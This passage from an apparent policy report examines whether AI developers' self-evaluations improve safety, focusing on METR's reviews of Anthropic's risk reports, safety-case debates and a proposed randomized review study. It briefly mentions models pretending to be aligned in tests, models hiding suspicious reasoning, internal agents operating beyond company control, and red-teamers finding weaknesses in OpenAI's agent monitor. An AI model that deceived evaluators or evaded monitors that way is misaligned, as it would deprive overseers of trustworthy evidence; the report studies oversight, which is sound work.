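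*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September for publishing as much as possible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. If they publish it, other scientists can disagree with their interpretation and tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. By that standard, the October 2025 review does fairly well because it sets out METR's objections to a public argument one by one. The November investigation, probably the most important of the five rounds, does much worse, though through no fault of METR's.

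METR's access to models is more of a worry than its income. It relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its reviews, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon give it free use of their models, which it needs for much of its research. METR is also not large. In an appeal for donors, METR (2025) wrote that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

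The sharpest criticism is in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

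The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR can't order Anthropic to change a safeguard, delay a model or produce a document. The point about independence is right in principle. But Gyges was writing in mid-September, before the two most damaging reviews came out, and METR's conduct since then counts against the idea that it is too friendly to criticise. Friendship could still affect what METR asks for or how much it trusts an answer, and the published reviews wouldn't reveal that.

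Gyges was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called on the leading developers to give outside evaluators such as METR continuous access, similar to an employee's, so they could verify safety practices and report incidents. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access to its models.

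None of METR's five rounds tests this arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have the new access, which Anthropic announced after they had agreed to do their review. McCandlish said that the November work was also separate. Evaluators inside the company could avoid some of the problems described above, such as learning about a survey from a summary or waiting for the company to find the right transcripts, but they would still be there by invitation.

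### Other developers

METR has also worked with Anthropic's competitors, but much less of this work consists of published reviews of a company's own risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without the companies' knowledge or control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started a small operation of this kind but could not have made it very robust.

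In October 2025, METR published a summary of its review of the methods OpenAI used to test the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. In August 2026, it published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Cotra considers that investigation a fairly successful example of transparency, although METR didn't publish the instructions it gave the AI systems it used.

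Two other non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have graded AI developers. SaferAI scored the companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% if a framework did not mention a practice to 100% if the company had carried it out in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic came first in both assessments, with 35 out of 100 from SaferAI and a C+ from the Future of Life Institute, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025).

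These grades allow comparisons that METR's reviews don't, but SaferAI's grades are close to a compliance score. A company can raise its score by writing a fuller framework, and reading that framework would not have revealed a missing survey answer or an unread transcript. METR's in-depth reviews also give developers an incentive to disclose less, because a developer that published less would have fewer mistakes found, whatever the quality of its work. Anthropic now has a long public list of mistakes in its self-evaluation because it published detailed risk reports and let critics see some of the material behind them.

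## How far the findings carry over to AI safety cases

Five reviews of one company can't show whether self-evaluation makes AI developers safer, so most of the evidence has to come from schools, hospitals, factories and banks. Some of it carries over easily. People at AI companies probably respond to a coming inspection much as Danish doctors and Norwegian managers do. Results that depended on measuring what users received are the hardest to carry over.

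### Standards, penalties and pace

Schools and clinics in the earlier studies mostly judged themselves against standards that a regulator or accreditation body had written, whereas AI developers largely write their own standards and can revise them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety measures by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. By then it had published capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the warning tests it had also promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

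The finding that compliance scores rise more easily than service quality applies less strongly to AI safety cases, because a developer that falls short of its own standard can change the standard instead of improving its documents. A closer precedent is the American state laws that required factories to write their own plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Those laws seem to have cut pollution, but a factory can weigh the solvent it wastes, and an AI developer has no equally direct way to measure risk.

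In the economic models, providers facing weak penalties have little reason to look for faults, and this applies well to AI developers. California's maximum fine is small compared with what these companies spend, and a developer that has never looked for a fault can honestly leave it out of its report. Professional concern may partly make up for the weak incentive. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon safeguard when it could have kept quiet.

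Regulators in older safety-critical industries have a stronger sanction. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries, from nuclear power to railways, and found that regulators can typically withhold or withdraw permission to operate. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model and fine the developer for refusing, but METR has neither power.

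The small number of AI developers is mainly a problem for researchers. Toffel and Short studied 688 factories that disclosed violations, whereas only six companies signed up to the White House deadline for auditors. Nobody can repeat the factory study with six companies, but self-evaluation could still work at each of them. Short and Toffel found that factories kept their promises better when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. This finding may even be easier to apply to AI, because a government could watch all six companies at once.

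Anthropic evaluates itself every three to six months, far more often than a hospital that prepares for a visit every three years, so its staff should get better at it with practice. However, the hospital in Abu Dhabi could keep its gains because anaesthesia was much the same job in 2012 as in 2010, while an AI developer's next report may cover a model with quite different abilities. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz thought this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. METR's reviews of the report followed in October and November.

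Evidence that a model can't do something dangerous goes out of date fastest, so the finding that gains last between inspections doesn't apply to it. Researchers call an argument built on such evidence an inability safety case, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats good ones as an urgent priority, using the risk of cyberattacks as its example. The finding about lasting gains could still apply to habits, such as keeping complete records of what models did in tests.

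The finding that an outside check depends on what inspectors examine carries over fully to AI, and may matter more there. A Danish doctor who wore short sleeves for the surveyors had to decide to do so, but a model may behave better during a test without anyone at the company intending it. Anthropic's list of what outside evaluators need, reported by Infobae, includes the skill to notice when a test has failed because the model was only pretending to be aligned. Few outsiders have that skill. Sujan and colleagues found that inexperience among both regulators and companies threatened the adoption of safety cases even in industries whose machinery is much better understood.

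### Why a clean record proves so little

Inspectors in Norway could count how many patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour. The most important outcome in an AI safety case is a catastrophe that has not happened, and a regulator can't wait for several catastrophes to find out which developers were right.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe in each reporting period is p, and that the periods are alike and independent. The chance of 20 periods without one is (1 − p)²⁰. A clean record rules out a value of p at 95% confidence only if that value would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time:

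(1 − p)²⁰ < 0.05, so p > 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Twenty clean periods rule out only a risk above about 14% per period. With a report every three to six months, collecting them would take five to ten years. A developer with a 10% risk per period would still have about a 12% chance of twenty clean periods. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take 299 clean periods, or at least 75 years.

The real position is worse because the periods are not alike. A year without incident with a weak model provides little reassurance about a strong one. Pooling six developers would give 120 periods and lower the limit to about 2.5%, but only if all six had the same risk of failure and their failures were independent. Developers that use similar training methods may share a flaw.

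Comparing developers that self-evaluate with those that don't would be harder still. If self-evaluation cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% per period, a study would need about 4,700 periods in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and around 70 catastrophes would occur across the two groups.

Researchers therefore have to measure something that comes before the catastrophe. Minor incidents may be a poor measure, even though they are more common. Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that figures for ordinary workplace injuries in the oil industry do not track the danger of a major accident; a platform with no injuries from falls, for example, can still have a corroded gas pipe.

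Testing a safeguard directly is more promising. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. Their test resembles what the drug company manager did when slipping weak samples into the laboratory to see whether anyone would catch them. The share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor catches measures service quality, and a developer can't raise it by writing a better report. But it covers only the tricks the testers thought of, so a monitor with a high score could still miss a new one.

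### Resident examiners and invited guests

When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026, it repeated Amodei's comparison with the supervisors inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access fairly well but its authority poorly.

| | Federal examiners at a large American bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The law requires it | Anthropic invited them |
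| Who picks them | The supervising agency | Anthropic |
| What they can see | All the bank's affairs, including customers' accounts | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| How they question staff | Under oath if necessary | As colleagues would |
| What can follow a serious finding | The agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove executives | METR can publish the finding |
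| What the public learns | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | METR's findings, minus redactions |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute the redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are better than those of the May review, when Anthropic still had a veto.

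The last row of the table favours METR. Bank examiners' confidentiality protects trade secrets and prevents panic, but it also keeps outsiders from judging the examiners. Supervisors who have authority don't always use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. German supervisors, who had far more power than METR, approved risk models that turned out to understate the banks' risk.

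Still, an examiner who finds something alarming can report it to an authority, whereas METR can only hope that publicity will put pressure on Anthropic. The others who might press the company have so far not done so. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

Invited evaluators also depend on companies' continued willingness to work with them. In its pilot with four companies in early 2026, METR took care not to encourage comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. A reader commenting on the report pointed out a footnote under which companies could leave the process silently. Bank supervisors, by contrast, rate every bank on the same scale, and no bank can opt out.

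In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objected that the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience behind them, he argued, while METR's six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This would be a serious problem if the six tried to check everything. Norway's inspectors got results by choosing one disease and returning to it, and METR's team could do the same with, for example, the monitoring of internal agents.

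The other evaluators have weaker positions. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic, which will pay Accenture and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer.

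That objection is reasonable, but payment alone doesn't make a check worthless. American companies pay the auditors who check their internal controls, and the check seems to remove about a third of the wrong declarations. Those auditors work to published standards and risk lawsuits and penalties if they do the job badly. AI evaluators don't yet have comparable standards or face comparable legal risks.

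### The argument over safety cases

British law came to require safety cases in several industries after disasters. In offshore oil, the disaster was the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. In a safety case, the operator has to identify the dangers and argue that it controls them, and the regulator then challenges the argument.

One advantage of a written argument is that critics can challenge its specific assumptions. Anthropic's case depended on being able to read its models' reasoning, so METR was able to press the company on whether training had taught the models to hide suspicious reasoning. A table of test scores would not have revealed that assumption.

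A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that the system is safe enough before critics must show that it is dangerous. This is valuable for new technology because evidence of harm may arrive too late. But it works only if someone can withhold approval when the developer's evidence is inadequate. When METR judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate in May 2026, people had been using the model for about three months. METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons, so keeping the model on sale may have been right, but nobody outside the company could have insisted on a better argument before release.

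The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, sums up her main objections. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). They often write the case after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much. The writing can also become an end in itself, which MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls a "Paperwork Culture", and the Nimrod aircraft is the standard example.

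Anthropic's staff survey, with its one-sided follow-up, closely fits the first objection. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Defenders of safety cases doubt that they are worse than the alternatives. One contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers saw no difference between how assessors work under safety cases and how they work in civil aviation, and knew of companies that submit the same material for the same equipment under both systems (*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*). Checklists can also tempt people to see only what they hope to find.

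Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore regime and so has a stake in its reputation, accepts the danger of bias but thinks a strong regulator can counter it. He also challenged Leveson's statement that industries such as offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, because she gave no source for it. The North Sea figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the new rules, so they can't be used to compare accident rates before and after. A 2003 literature review that he quotes is more useful. It found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so rigorously before they wrote a safety case.

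Some supporters of safety cases admit that the evidence for them is poor. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern technique, found little evidence beyond interviews, literature reviews and detailed anecdotes. They argue in *Safety Cases* that researchers should ask whether a safety case does more good than another use of the same effort. That is close to this report's question of whether self-evaluation improves quality when external inspection is also present.

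Hospitals are one of the few settings where researchers have looked closely at what safety cases do in practice. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and Lamé, 2023) examined 13 safety cases from nine British hospitals and drew on 143 interviews with project teams and senior leaders. Preparing the safety cases brought hazards together in one document and sometimes revealed new ones. Teams fixed some of these hazards, but front-line staff lacked the power to fix many of them, and some were beyond the hospital's control. Senior leaders found the safety cases useful for understanding risks but were less confident in relying on them for assurance that the service was safe. They also faced an awkward choice between addressing a hazard described in a safety case and addressing other problems that were already harming patients.

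Sujan and colleagues reached a similar view from their review of other industries. They advised hospitals to use safety cases to set out their risks, but thought safety cases were less suitable for proving to a regulator that those risks were acceptable. The same advice would suit AI developers. METR found many errors when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, but its reviews couldn't make the reports reliable proof of safety.

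Work on AI has so far repeated some of the old mistakes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers mostly write safety cases about the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. A developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has much weaker evidence that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack but does not explain why that evidence is enough.

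In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) start from a more basic question: "What is the system?" Design documents define the system for an aircraft's flight controls, but an AI model can gain new abilities when someone connects it to better tools, so a safety case for the model alone may not cover the system people use.

Hawkins proposes that whoever writes a safety case should argue against it while writing it. His example is a case for an insulin pump, whose main claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, rests on claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. After each step, the writer has to look for evidence that a claim is false or that the reasons given for it don't support it. METR's point about hidden reasoning was a challenge of the second kind. Hawkins also wants independent reviewers to examine the case during development.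 His paper illustrates the method but does not test whether it produces safer pumps.

### Is it too early to audit?

Cotra's complaint about vague claims is also a reason not to audit them yet. An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to check it, and she argued in September 2026 that AI has neither. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and a model's good results on behavioural tests may only mean that training taught it to do well on them. She would rather outside investigators formed and tested their own hypotheses about the risks. Shared standards could come later, once companies and outside scientists know what each developer does and how well it works.

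Feakins and colleagues had already answered a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases. They replied that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. On this view, Greenblatt was objecting to bad safety cases.

The best reply to Cotra extends this argument by pointing out that developers have a reason to make their claims precise when they must defend them to a reviewer. When METR asked Anthropic to confirm its assumptions in 2025, Anthropic found that one of them was doubtful. When METR asked for records in 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident. Both requests arose from reviewing the company's claims, and both produced the kind of new evidence Cotra wants.

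Her objection still applies to any pass-or-fail audit. A reviewer who starts from a company's report is also likely to stay with the questions the company chose, and the report may leave out the most important danger. For now, it would make sense for outsiders to check risk reports for errors and do independent research, but refuse to certify anybody. The White House timetable makes this harder because the auditors are due before the standards.

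### A study that developers could run

The ideal trial would compare inspected developers that evaluate themselves with inspected developers that don't. California requires the largest developers to assess their risks, so nobody can run this trial there, and few people would want to. A feasible study could instead test whether the prospect of an outside review makes a self-evaluation more accurate and leads the developer to improve its safeguards.

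Suppose six developers each write a risk report with eight sections, one for each kind of risk. Before anyone starts writing, an outside body randomly picks 16 of the 48 sections and tells the developers that reviewers will definitely examine those. Each of the other 32 has an even chance of review. Once the reports are final, a second random draw picks 16 of those 32. The reviewers then examine all 32 selected sections without knowing which ones the developers had been warned about.

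The first thing to compare is the number of errors, weighted by severity. Reviewers would have to work from the version written before they asked any questions, as METR did in its original reviews of the February sabotage report and the section on automated research.

Sixteen sections in each group would be just about enough. If reviewers find an average of ten errors per section without a warning, and the warning cuts this to seven, a study with 15 sections per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten is a guess, but METR's first review listed a similar number of issues (12). The calculation also assumes that error counts vary only by chance. If their variance is twice as large, the study would need about 30 sections per group, or two rounds.

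The second comparison is of safeguards. The researchers would record what each developer changed between the first draw and six months after publication, and test important safeguards with planted misbehaviour at both dates. Someone who doesn't know the groups should judge how much each change matters, because developers could otherwise fill the list with minor fixes. If the sections with a warning have fewer errors but their safeguards are no better, the developers have mainly produced better documents for the inspector. If the monitors also catch more of the planted misbehaviour, the prospect of review has improved safety.

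The main weakness is that the same staff might write both kinds of section. They could move effort from one to the other, which would exaggerate the effect, or become more careful everywhere, which would hide it. Assigning whole companies to one group or the other would avoid this, but there are only 20 ways to split six companies into two groups of three. Even the clearest result, with every company in one group doing better than every company in the other, would occur by chance one time in ten.

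Developers would also have to believe that some sections might not be reviewed. That is already hard to believe at Anthropic, where METR has an office, and it will become hard to believe at other developers as the new auditors arrive, so the first round should start soon.
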